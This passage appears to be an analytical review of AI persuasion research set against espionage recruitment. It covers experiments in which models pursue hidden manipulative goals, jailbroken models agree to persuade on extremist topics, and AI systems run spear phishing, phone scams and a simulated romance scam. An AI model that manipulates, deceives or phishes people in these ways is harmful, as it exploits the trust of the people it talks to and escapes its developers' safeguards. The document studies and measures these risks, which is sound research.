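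Trends in recruitment are a little easier to observe than success rates. In 2025 Stars and Stripes reported that the CIA's success in recruiting foreigners had declined sharply, and one former official said the number of new agents had fallen by double-digit percentages since 2019. The pandemic had stopped the parties and meetings where officers find potential recruits. Cameras, facial recognition and phone tracking had also made it much harder to meet anyone secretly. Glenn Chafetz, a former CIA officer, pointed out that the data last forever, so a security service may discover a meeting months after it took place.

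These causes could have reduced recruitment even if officers are as persuasive as before. Officers now reach fewer people, and those people have better reasons to be afraid. From 2010 China broke up a network of CIA agents and executed or imprisoned as many as two dozen of them. When an officer promises to keep someone safe, she has to trust the competence of the whole service, and the officer's charm can do little to make up for a bad record. Part of the fall in recruitment may have been deliberate. Susan Miller, who ran several CIA stations before retiring in 2024, said that the agency had become pickier and that she would rather have one good agent than 20 mediocre ones.

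The CIA has started advertising for volunteers. In 2023 it released videos aimed at Russians unhappy about the war in Ukraine, and in May 2025 it released two in Mandarin that play on inequality and the sudden disappearance of senior officials in China's purges. The videos explain how to contact the agency anonymously. Officials said that some Russians had got in touch as a result but gave no details. The CIA can't choose individual targets this way, but it can reach many people, some of whom may already be close to a decision.

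### Proposals for using AI

Former officers and policy researchers have suggested using AI at every step of the recruitment cycle. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes AI systems that would search large datasets for people with access and a grievance. The systems would then build their psychological profiles, hold hundreds of long conversations at once and deliver personalised pitches. An accountable human would still make the final decision to recruit.

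SCSP illustrates this with a story set in 2028. An AI system notices that a researcher in a foreign ministry seems frustrated and withdrawn, and it starts a conversation with him on a technical message board under a false identity. Within about a week, the researcher offers a secure way to stay in contact, and a human officer takes over. SCSP acknowledges that a language model wrote the story. It shows what the designers of such a system might hope for, but it is not evidence that a real official would behave this way.

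The report also seems inconsistent about persuasion. Its summary describes AI systems building rapport and trust with their targets over long periods. A few pages later, it describes winning the trust needed for someone to betray their country as a process "that an algorithm cannot perform". These could both be true if a machine can start building trust but a human has to finish, as happens in the story. SCSP based its findings on workshops and unclassified research, and did not test for either claim whether people would trust such a system with a secret.

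In most of what Mulligan proposes, a human officer still talks to the agent. Before a meeting, the officer would give a model the agent's social media posts and the service's own files, and the model would suggest what language to use, which topics to avoid and how to answer likely objections. It could also advise the officer through an earpiece during the meeting. Mulligan thinks that models already rival humans at persuasion in "specific, bounded settings" and cites experiments, but he extrapolates from those settings to recruiting spies. He says the article is about what services ought to do, and he makes few claims about what they are doing now.

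Agents could also use AI to deceive their officers. Mulligan warns that someone with a plausible job title and no secrets could use a language model to invent a steady supply of them, whereas few people used to have the imagination to keep up such a lie for long. AI might also help catch these fabricators. Mulligan cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field, where the liar may have practised and has far more to lose.

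His proposal for walk-ins is the one closest to current technology. An "AI officer" would handle the first contact and screen out cranks and impostors, so human officers would meet fewer dangerous strangers. With most walk-ins, the service would lose very little by doing this. But Ames was also a walk-in, and he gave the KGB its list of names because of how someone treated him after he arrived. Even if a screening system had correctly judged him to be genuine, he could still have left with his $50,000 without writing the list.

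## What AI persuasion evaluations measure, and against which people

Mulligan's claim that models already rival human persuaders in some settings is based on experiments, most of which share the same design. These experiments usually measure opinions, less often actions, and only a few include a human persuader for comparison.

### The standard experiment

*How do AI models persuade?* reports a large study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its academic partners. The study used the design already described, with a control group and ratings before and after a conversation.

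Researchers use a control group because people's ratings drift. Someone who rates a statement 40 may rate it 44 fifteen minutes later, perhaps because the questionnaire made her think about it. If researchers assign people to the groups at random, the drift should be about the same in both, so subtracting the control group's average final rating from the other group's removes it.

Researchers usually adjust for people's starting ratings too, which makes the estimate more precise. If people who start at 40 end at 55 after talking to the model and at 42 in the control group, the shift is 13 points.

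AISI tested 19 models on more than 76,000 people and 707 political issues. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point to the persuasive effect. Telling the model to emphasise facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade, a larger gain than from storytelling or moral appeals. Further training on persuasive conversations mattered more than model size, and it made one small open model as persuasive as much larger ones. Testing a model as released may therefore understate what someone could achieve by retraining it, which is a problem for any argument that the model is safe because it can't persuade people well enough to do harm.

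AISI's models tailored arguments about public policy, whereas a recruiter studies an official to find out what she needs and whom she trusts. Nobody in the experiment had anything to gain comparable to what a recruiter can offer an official. These differences may explain why the result for tailoring looks odd beside the months that recruiters spend getting to know someone.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

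Hackenburg and colleagues made the most thorough comparison with humans, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of their four experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy issues by text for a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

The human persuaders included the debaters and ordinary online workers already described, 87 winners of a three-week persuasion tournament that began with 1,154 online workers, and 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

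| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Four days' notice, 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice, 8 hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters, coached | 43 | A further 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

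The AI systems shifted opinion by about 13 points on average and beat every group. The comparison with the coached debaters comes only from the experiment they took part in, where the AI shifted opinion by slightly more than that average. The debaters had even chosen the issues, picking those they expected to argue best.

During coaching, debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them and reread their own conversations, marked with how far each participant's opinion had moved. They could also see what the AI would have written instead at any point in a conversation. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be due to chance.

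Among people who initially opposed a stance, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various human groups. These figures are more informative than the average shift when the goal is to persuade a particular person. They suggest that the AI would be clearly more likely than a debater to win over one particular opponent, but would still fail more often than not. This applies to opinions on public policy, which people lose nothing by changing.

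Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. This decay would matter little to a caller who needs a password within hours, but it would matter more to an intelligence officer who needs an agent to stay persuaded for years.

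### A tie at human speed

The AI wrote 294 words per message on average and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In one experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI roughly match the debaters' message length and response time, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

So the AI's advantage came from writing a lot, quickly, which is possible in a text chat but not on a telephone call. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, each of its messages would take two minutes to read aloud, and few people would listen to a caller who talked for that long at a time. A model that had to speak at human speed might be no better than a good debater, though none of these experiments tested speech.

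### How much difference the individual persuader makes

Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign of the extraordinary gift that stories about con artists suggest a few people have. They estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI's average of 13.9 points in those experiments. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9. Within each human group, the standard deviation between persuaders was about 0.7 points, so about 95% of debaters would fall within a point and a half of the debaters' average.

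The estimates for individuals are rough, however. Each debater held about 18 conversations in the first experiment. If final ratings vary by 20 points for reasons unrelated to the persuader, an average over 18 conversations is uncertain by almost 5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues allowed for this by pulling each estimate towards the group's average, which also makes an exceptional persuader harder to detect. Without that adjustment, three persuaders scored above the AI by a margin that would normally count as significant, but chance alone would have produced about 16 such scores.

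The result is convincing for short text debates on set topics, but it may not apply to a task with more room for skill. Managers of scam compounds, who have money at stake, trust only their best people to close a fraud, presumably because others would do it less well.

### Why more information persuades

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI outperforms human persuaders by making more checkable claims in a conversation. It made about 37 at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. This group-level result doesn't explain why one participant was persuaded and another wasn't. Slowing the AI also lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of how well it understood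 them.

The relationship is roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims adds about the same number of points. Between the two versions of the AI, an increase from 12 to 37 claims went with a gain of 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, the coached debaters' 54% increase in claims should have gained them about 1.6 points, which is consistent with the one point they gained.

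But the same arithmetic doesn't explain the tie. The reported increase implies that the coached debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12, so it should have led by more than three points. The debaters seem to have been more persuasive with each claim, or to have persuaded people partly by other means. A statistical test that included the slowed AI and adjusted for the number of claims also favoured the humans, although chance could explain that result.

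The quantity of claims mattered more than their accuracy. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The correlation between the share of false claims and the feeling that the other party had lied was only 0.05. This may not apply to fraud, because the claims were about public policy, where most people have little to check them against, whereas an employee usually knows whether her company has a department called "W-2 Administration".

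### Giving away a pound

The fourth experiment measured compliance. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The canvassers knew the charity because their firm had raised money for it from 2016 to 2023. Earlier research had found that dense information, which is effective at changing opinions, is less effective at getting people to take political action. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore told the AI to focus on what an individual donation would achieve.

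Compared with a control group that had chatted about something else, people who talked to the canvassers gave about 7p more and people who talked to the AI gave about 21p more. The AI's effect on the amount given was thus more than three times as large, but the share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers. Much of the difference in amounts came from larger gifts. The six-point difference would matter more to a tester who needs one employee to say yes and gains nothing if that employee is enthusiastic.

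At the follow-up about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The experiment is still the closest direct comparison with the professions in the earlier sections, because its human persuaders make a living by getting strangers to give money. But it capped what they could get at £1. In its real campaigns for Save the Children, the firm raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. The experiment can't show whether the AI would keep its lead at that amount, let alone when someone's savings are at stake.

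### Hidden goals in policy, finance and health

Akbulut and colleagues looked specifically for manipulation. Their 10,101 participants, in the UK, the US and India, talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or food supplements. The model had a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a risky fund. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics in one condition, and in the other to pursue its goal without deceiving anyone or inventing misinformation.

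A third group of participants read cards instead of talking to a model. The cards were one-sided too, so the experiment compares conversation with reading slanted text. It has no human persuader, so it can't show whether the model manipulates better or worse than a person.

Participants who started on the opposite side of the scale from the model's goal counted as switching if they crossed the midpoint. Each domain also had a test involving money. Depending on the domain, participants could donate part of a bonus to a civic group, invest a bonus in the strategy they had just chosen, or give up part of a bonus for a trial of a supplement. The organisations and products were fictitious.

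| Outcome | Cards | AI, not told to manipulate | AI, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which make the difference look larger. In finance, 327 people switched funds and 175 didn't after talking to the openly manipulative model, so the odds of switching were 1.87. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 didn't, so the odds were 0.54. The odds ratio is 3.4, but the share of people who switched was less than twice as high with the model (65%) as with the cards (35%).

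The model changed people's beliefs more than it changed what they did with their money. In policy and health, the differences in the money tests could be due to chance. The effect on investing was real but modest. It is hard to interpret because people backed whatever strategy they had settled on, so the test measures confidence in a decision as well as obedience to the model.

Results from one domain didn't predict those from another. The model did worst in health, where participants found it repetitive and less knowledgeable, possibly because its built-in safeguards made it stick closely to its instructions. The health cards, written as reviews from a focus group, were also unusually convincing, which made them harder for the model to beat.

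Indian participants strengthened their existing beliefs less often than participants from the other countries in policy and health, but were more likely to commit to an action or part with money. Whether they appear harder or easier to influence in those domains therefore depends on whether a test measures beliefs or actions.

### Manipulative language is a poor guide to success

Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used eight manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when its instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they didn't. More than three times as much manipulation produced no significant difference in any of the policy outcomes. (It did make some difference in finance and health.)

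People were less likely to move towards the model's position after it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so after it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. The model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting, so this doesn't show that guilt backfires. The counts of these tactics are also uncertain because another language model did the counting. Its labels agreed with those of experts on clear examples, but matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

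A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. For *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues recruited 1,035 people in the US and UK who wanted everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. Participants exchanged five to ten messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model had a hidden incentive in some conversations, either harmful (such as encouraging emotional dependence on the AI) or benign, and none in others. Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation.

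Shen and colleagues then ran four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion on the transcripts. Of the nine resulting scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and only weakly (0.137). Language models asked to predict each person's final rating did better, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 between predicted and actual changes.

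Beliefs in this study moved by 3.3 points on average, but the median change was close to zero and the standard deviation was about 22 points. Most people barely moved, while some moved a long way in one direction or the other. Part of that spread is ordinary drift between two answers to the same question. Still, someone for whom any target will do would be more interested in the people at the far end of that spread than in the average.

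Evaluators can't judge a model's influence from transcripts alone. A test that counts manipulative phrases could pass a model that changes people's minds and fail one that changes nobody's. Con artists would also be hard to catch this way, since a caller may patiently help an employee install software without saying anything manipulative.

### Secrets and attachment

Two other AISI projects study behavior closer to that of social engineers and romance scammers. Gausen divides influence into deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking, or behavior that encourages people to treat a model as a social partner.

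To study deception, AISI had 16,000 people play social deduction games, in which players work out what the others are hiding. Participants had an incentive not to share information if their conversation partner was an AI. Gausen reports that AI systems were "superhuman" at extracting secrets. Of the evaluations described here, this one is the most like a social engineering test, because the targets had something to protect and a reason to be suspicious. But Gausen's talk gives no success rate for either the AI systems or the humans, and players risk only the game's reward by revealing a secret. Players also expect deception, unlike an employee at work.

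In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied attachment to AI. They altered a model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder by a controlled amount, and assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five versions. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

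People who had a relationship-seeking version of the model reported more sadness when the conversations ended than people who had a colder one, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. They also felt better understood, by 10 points. They relied on the model slightly more and were slightly more comfortable telling it personal things, by between 2 and 3 points each. A moderately warm model produced the most attachment, and the warmest version put some people off. At first, participants found the warm versions much more engaging than the cold ones, but most of that difference had disappeared by the end of the month, while their sadness at parting had grown.

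Four weeks is long for an experiment and is within the range of a romance-baiting scam's middle stage, but total contact was less than three and a half hours and the model never asked for anything. In the study, warmth made people a little more attached, but the study didn't test whether attached people would be more likely to do what the model asked. It also didn't include a human friend or a scammer for comparison.

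*RealityTest*, also from AISI (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues), tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when someone asks. This matters for pretexts because a model that always admits to being an AI would have trouble posing as a colleague from IT.

### Whether a model will try

A model that could manipulate people might still refuse to. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measures whether models try to persuade, regardless of whether they succeed. In this test, developed at the research organisation FAR.AI, the researchers instruct a model to persuade a user of one of 600 statements, which range from harmless opinions to terrorist recruitment and violent crime. Another model plays the user, and a third judges whether the first tried to persuade it. Because no human is involved, the researchers can include topics that would be unethical to test on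 people.

Results vary greatly between models and between releases of the same model. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (February 2026), Kowal, Timm and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade on the clearly harmful topics less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time on a setting that limited its reasoning and about 25% on one that allowed more. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 35% of the time.

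A refusal rate near 100% is reassuring evidence about a model's safeguards, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the ability to persuade. An attacker may get round those safeguards. Kowal and colleagues found in the 2025 paper that jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) increased the models' willingness to comply. Most requests a con artist would make also look far less alarming than terrorist recruitment, and a model has no reason to refuse to write a friendly message to a stranger.

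### Tests in developers' own reports

Developers publish some manipulation results in the model card or system card they release with a model. The results in Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro came from the method that Akbulut and colleagues later described in full. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google's accompanying safety report found that the model tried to manipulate people more often than earlier models did, but found no evidence that it succeeded more often.

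That second finding is weaker than it sounds. On one of the measures, the odds of changing someone's belief had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the test was too small to tell this from chance. Kowal and colleagues argue that the most likely explanation is that the newer model is more persuasive. The estimate points that way, but it is too uncertain to be strong evidence for anything. To show that manipulation had not increased, a developer would need a test large enough to detect an increase.

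Kowal and colleagues describe two cheaper tests that OpenAI has used, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, in which one model tries to get another to donate money or say a particular word. These tests at least measure an action, but the target is a language model, and researchers dispute how well language models stand in for people. A model that easily gets money from another model may be good at persuasion, or it may have found a weakness that humans don't share.

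### What each result is a comparison with

The claim that a model is "more persuasive" depends on the comparison, and only some of these studies compared AI with people.

| Study | Target | Contact | At stake for the target | AI compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Study participants | One conversation | Nothing | No persuasion |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, opinions | Online volunteers | About 14 minutes | Nothing | Laypeople, debaters, canvassers |
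| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Online volunteers | About 10 minutes | £1 | Canvassers |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Online volunteers | Five or more exchanges | A bonus of up to £3 | One-sided cards |
| Gausen, deception | Players of a game | A game | A reward in the game | Humans |
| Kirk and colleagues | British adults | Four weeks of short chats | Nothing | Colder versions of the model |
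| Shen and colleagues | Online volunteers | 5 to 10 exchanges | Nothing | The model without a hidden incentive |
| Kowal and colleagues | A simulated user | A short conversation | Nothing | Other models |

None of the people in the table was a designated target. The researchers could replace a participant who dropped out or a simulated conversation that went wrong.

The canvassers are the only people in the table who influence strangers for a living, yet in text they changed opinions less than amateur debaters did. Canvassing may teach people to raise money rather than argue about policy, or to talk rather than type. Either way, the result is a reason not to rank professionals by a task they don't normally do. A romance scammer who worked by text would be used to typing but might do no better than the canvassers at changing someone's view of a policy in 14 minutes, and we would learn very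 little from his score about what he could do in three months.

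## AI systems tested on phishing, phone fraud and romance scams

A few research teams have given AI systems a fraudster's task, such as getting a stranger to click on a link, reveal a password or install an app. These tests are more comparable to the record of human fraudsters than opinion ratings are. But only some of the teams also had people attempt the task, and those people were not professional criminals.

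### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues simulated the middle stage of a romance-baiting scam, when a worker wins the victim's trust. They enrolled 32 volunteers, mostly from a university community, in what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a person and the other an AI system, but the volunteers thought both were people. Ten withdrew, leaving 22.

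The AI and human partners both followed a day-by-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, although the conversations stayed platonic. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, compared with 18% for the human partners. Volunteers also gave the AI higher scores for trust (p = 0.007; chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time).

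In a group of 22, those percentages are ten people and four people. Ten out of 22 is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 65%, and four out of 22 with a true rate from about 7% to 39%.

Every volunteer received both requests, so only those who installed exactly one app can show which partner was more persuasive. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people installed only the AI's app and nobody installed only the human's. By an exact test, chance would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, then ten people installed only the AI's app and four only the human's, a split that chance would produce about 18% of the time. The result therefore favours the AI, but how strongly depends on how many people installed both apps.

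The evidence on trust is firmer because it comes from a graded score from all 22 people. The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust and on feeling connected. It was less certain on reliability, which covers whether the partner would keep a promise (p = 0.076), but a sample this small could easily miss a real difference. Reliability might matter more to a fraudster who is about to ask for money.

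The ten people who withdrew did so for lack of time or interest, and a real scammer would lose people for the same reasons. Counting these ten as failures lowers the success rates to 31% for the AI and 13% for the human partners.

### What the trial compared

The human partner recommended a puzzle game, and the AI recommended a productivity tool. Two days earlier, the AI had mentioned that it was helping a friend to improve that tool. Some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity tool, or seen installing it as a favour. Randomising which partner recommended which app would have ruled this out.

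The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and took part as part of their jobs. They resembled new recruits in a scam compound, but without the quotas, threats or months of practice. Gressel and colleagues accept that real scammers would probably do better. The trial also did not compare the AI with the senior scammers who close the frauds.

Some of the AI's advantage may have come from giving people more attention. Volunteers sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and several praised it as a good listener. It was available all day and could restart conversations that had gone quiet. Constant availability would serve a criminal as well as skill would, but it wouldn't show that the AI was better at conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI to human speed, its lead over debaters disappeared, but the romance trial did not test a slowed AI.

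The setting also made the task easier for both partners. The volunteers had agreed to talk to strangers, and the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so in effect the university vouched for them. A scammer has to get a reply from someone who hasn't agreed to talk, and then ask for far more than an installation.

When the researchers revealed afterwards that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly picked which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Some volunteers had briefly had doubts during the week, but nearly all of them had explained their doubts away.

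Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the AI's messages, and GPT-4o handled summaries and other support. Both models have long been superseded, so the trial may understate what a current system could do. The trial is weak evidence that AI outperforms professional scammers, but better evidence that a model from early 2025 could keep up a false friendship for a week and then get a small favour, probably at least as often as briefly trained people could.

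### Spear phishing by experts and by models

Experiments with email are larger and easier to score, because a server can record who clicks on a link. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* describes an early experiment with 112 participants, in which 37% of recipients clicked a link in emails written by GPT-4. The rate was 74% for emails that people wrote using a set of rules for credible phishing, and 62% for emails that combined the two methods.

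A later experiment found no gap between human experts and a fully automated AI system. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary phishing email, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by the fully automated AI system, and 56% for emails by the AI system with human corrections. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, the journal version (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), gives the same rates.

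Each group had about 25 people, so despite the tie, the true difference could be as much as 28 percentage points in either direction.

The experts and the AI also did different jobs. The experts wrote one email inviting students from any field to join research projects, and it went to everyone in their group. The AI looked up each recipient online and wrote an individual email about that person's work. Its research was accurate and useful for 88% of people, and for 4% it described the wrong person. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, it took about 34 minutes per person. The experiment shows that individual AI emails matched one good human email written for a whole group, but an expert who spent half an hour on each recipient might have done better.

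Participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails in return for a $5 gift card or donation, so an unfamiliar sender would not have surprised them. But only 60 of the 101 clicked or claimed their reward within a week. Some of the others may never have opened the email, in which case the success rates among those who did would be higher.

In the largest comparison, a human expert did better than an AI system. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. They found public information about 4,010 of them and randomly chose 100 of these for a senior researcher with expertise in phishing to write to. The researcher spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing the message. An automated system wrote to another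 3,310, using the same kind of information and the same invented senders.

Of the 99 people who received the researcher's emails, 24 clicked (24.2%). Of the 3,177 who received the AI's emails, 330 clicked (10.4%, or 10.0% of all the AI's emails sent). Because only 99 people received the researcher's emails, the true click rate for those emails could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's rate.

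| Experiment | Clicked on AI emails | Clicked on human emails | The human writers' task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* | 37% | 74% | Follow rules for credible phishing |
| Heiding and colleagues | 54% | 54% | Write one email for about 25 people |
| Czybik and colleagues | 10% | 24% | Write to each person in seven minutes |

The models probably explain much of the difference between the last two rows. Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. Czybik and colleagues used small open models that an attacker could run privately. In a small side trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets than these models did. The German employees had also received a phishing warning a week before the emails began. The warning would have lowered the rates for both the human and the AI, so it doesn't explain the gap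 between them.

The human rate reflects the work of one person with seven minutes per email, so a model or another person could do better. Czybik and colleagues nevertheless treat it as an upper bound on what more advanced models might achieve.

They also report that personalising emails with AI almost tripled the click rate compared with generic phishing. That overstates the effect of personalisation, because most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information about them, who may differ in other ways. Of the roughly 600 employees with public information who received generic emails, 5% to 7% clicked, depending on whether a person or a model wrote the email. Among employees with public information, personalisation therefore raised the click rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

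Human writers seem to offer little advantage for generic emails. Across the whole university, 4.1% clicked on the human-written version and 3.7% on the AI-written one. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) compared human and AI writers on roughly 9,000 employees of another large university, and Czybik and colleagues summarise it as showing that AI can match people.

### When more information doesn't help

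About 6% of the employees with the most public information clicked on the AI's personalised emails, compared with more than 12% of those with less information online. Czybik and colleagues found that the models used facts directly when they had only a few, but paraphrased and drifted away from the person's actual work when they had a lot of material.

This weakness could matter for designated targets, who may be senior people with long public records. A human researcher would read such a record and choose the most useful detail. Better models may do this too, so the weakness could be specific to the models tested.

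*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 180 American workers about phishing emails that GPT-4o had written for them. The least personal emails mentioned only the person's workplace, while the most personal used a colleague's name and a shared project. The odds that people would say they'd click rose by 28% with each of the three steps up in personal detail, roughly doubling overall. But details that were wrong, vague or out of place made people suspicious. The participants knew that every email was fake and only said what they would do, so the trend is more informative than the rates.

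An attacker's choice between a person and a model also depends on the target. The German system cost about three cents per email, or roughly 30 cents per click, while the human needed about 29 minutes of work per click. An attacker with thousands of interchangeable targets would choose the machine despite its lower success rate, but one who needs a particular person to click would spend seven minutes of human work on the email to raise the chance from 10% to 24%.

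### Automated telephone calls

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues had an AI system talk live by telephone with 240 volunteers. Each volunteer played a secretary at an invented company and answered three calls. In one of the calls, the system tried to get a fictitious secret, which was either the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's login or Social Security number. It succeeded with 124 volunteers (52%).

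| What the volunteers were told | Revealed the secret | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| To be professional | 46 of 60 | 77% |
| Not to give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 | 58% |
| The same, with examples of confidential information | 23 of 60 | 38% |
| That callers had deceived the company before | 20 of 60 | 33% |

The volunteers gave up the executive's number most often (49 of 80) and the login least often (35 of 80), so they treated the secrets somewhat differently even though every secret was made up.

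The rates for unwarned and strongly warned volunteers are higher than the 40% and 17% that student callers achieved at the University of Twente, but the comparison is weak evidence of who was more persuasive. The Twente employees believed the request was real and were risking their own computers, whereas the volunteers here had nothing to lose and had been told to help callers. One volunteer gave the AI the chief executive's number, then commented that the IT company they worked for never gives it out.

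The experiment had no human caller, so it can't show whether a person would have done better. The system sometimes interrupted people who were spelling out a password, and 82% of volunteers said afterwards that they had realised immediately or after a few exchanges that they were talking to an AI. Of the 116 volunteers who kept the secret, 48 had put the caller off, for example by suggesting an email or another colleague, and the system then ended the call. A human caller might have tried the other colleague, as the contestants at DEF CON did.

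A much larger study compared AI voices with human ones but did not involve conversations. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls and asked how they would respond. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply, rising to 36% for calls that seemed to come from a relative in distress. Participants rated the best AI voices about as highly as human ones, and sometimes slightly higher.

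"Would or might" includes people who were unsure, and nobody was at risk of losing money. The answers were predictions, which proved unreliable at Twente. The true rate could be higher than 16.5% among people who stay on the line, and far lower among everyone a fraudster calls. The study is better evidence that synthetic voices now pass as human than that an AI can persuade someone.

The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive people found the caller. This is unsurprising because the same people answered both questions, and someone inclined to comply will probably say the caller was persuasive.

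*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) found that voice agents could carry out the practical steps of common telephone scams and try again when a victim gave them faulty information. The paper notes that it did not test whether the agents could convince anyone. A fraudster has to persuade the target and carry out these steps in the same call, while dealing with someone who has something to lose.

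### Older adults

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. The rate per email was lower, at 4.5%, because most volunteers received more than one.

The 11% in California is the share who clicked on a link, so it isn't directly comparable to the 12% of older adults who gave personal information in the Chicago experiment. Clicking takes a second and may do no harm, while giving information to a caller is already a loss. The Californians had also agreed to take part in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. Since none of them received a human-written email, the result can't show whether AI made the emails more effective.

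The emails came from several companies' models. Meta's models got eight clicks from 91 emails, while DeepSeek's got none from 40. Even that gap could be due to chance, and the emails used different stories, so these results don't show which models are better at deceiving people.

One of the people who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank had stopped the payment. His case illustrates that someone who clicks may still be far from losing money.

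### How criminals use AI

Between late 2024 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders from scam compounds about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers used it to improve their writing, translate messages and draft replies based on a victim's earlier messages. Most compounds also used AI-altered faces or voices, for example in short video calls to convince victims that a false identity was real.

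The researchers found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the sample was not random. Still, the insiders all agreed, which suggests that the practice was common. It also means that many of the people behind the successful scams in the fraud figures were already working with a language model.

Automation was less advanced. Fewer than 35% of the insiders described trials such as generating opening messages or helping one worker talk to several victims at once. Gressel and colleagues received no reports of an AI system that handled the whole trust-building stage, or a whole fraud, by itself. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models. Compounds also still left the closing stage to senior staff.

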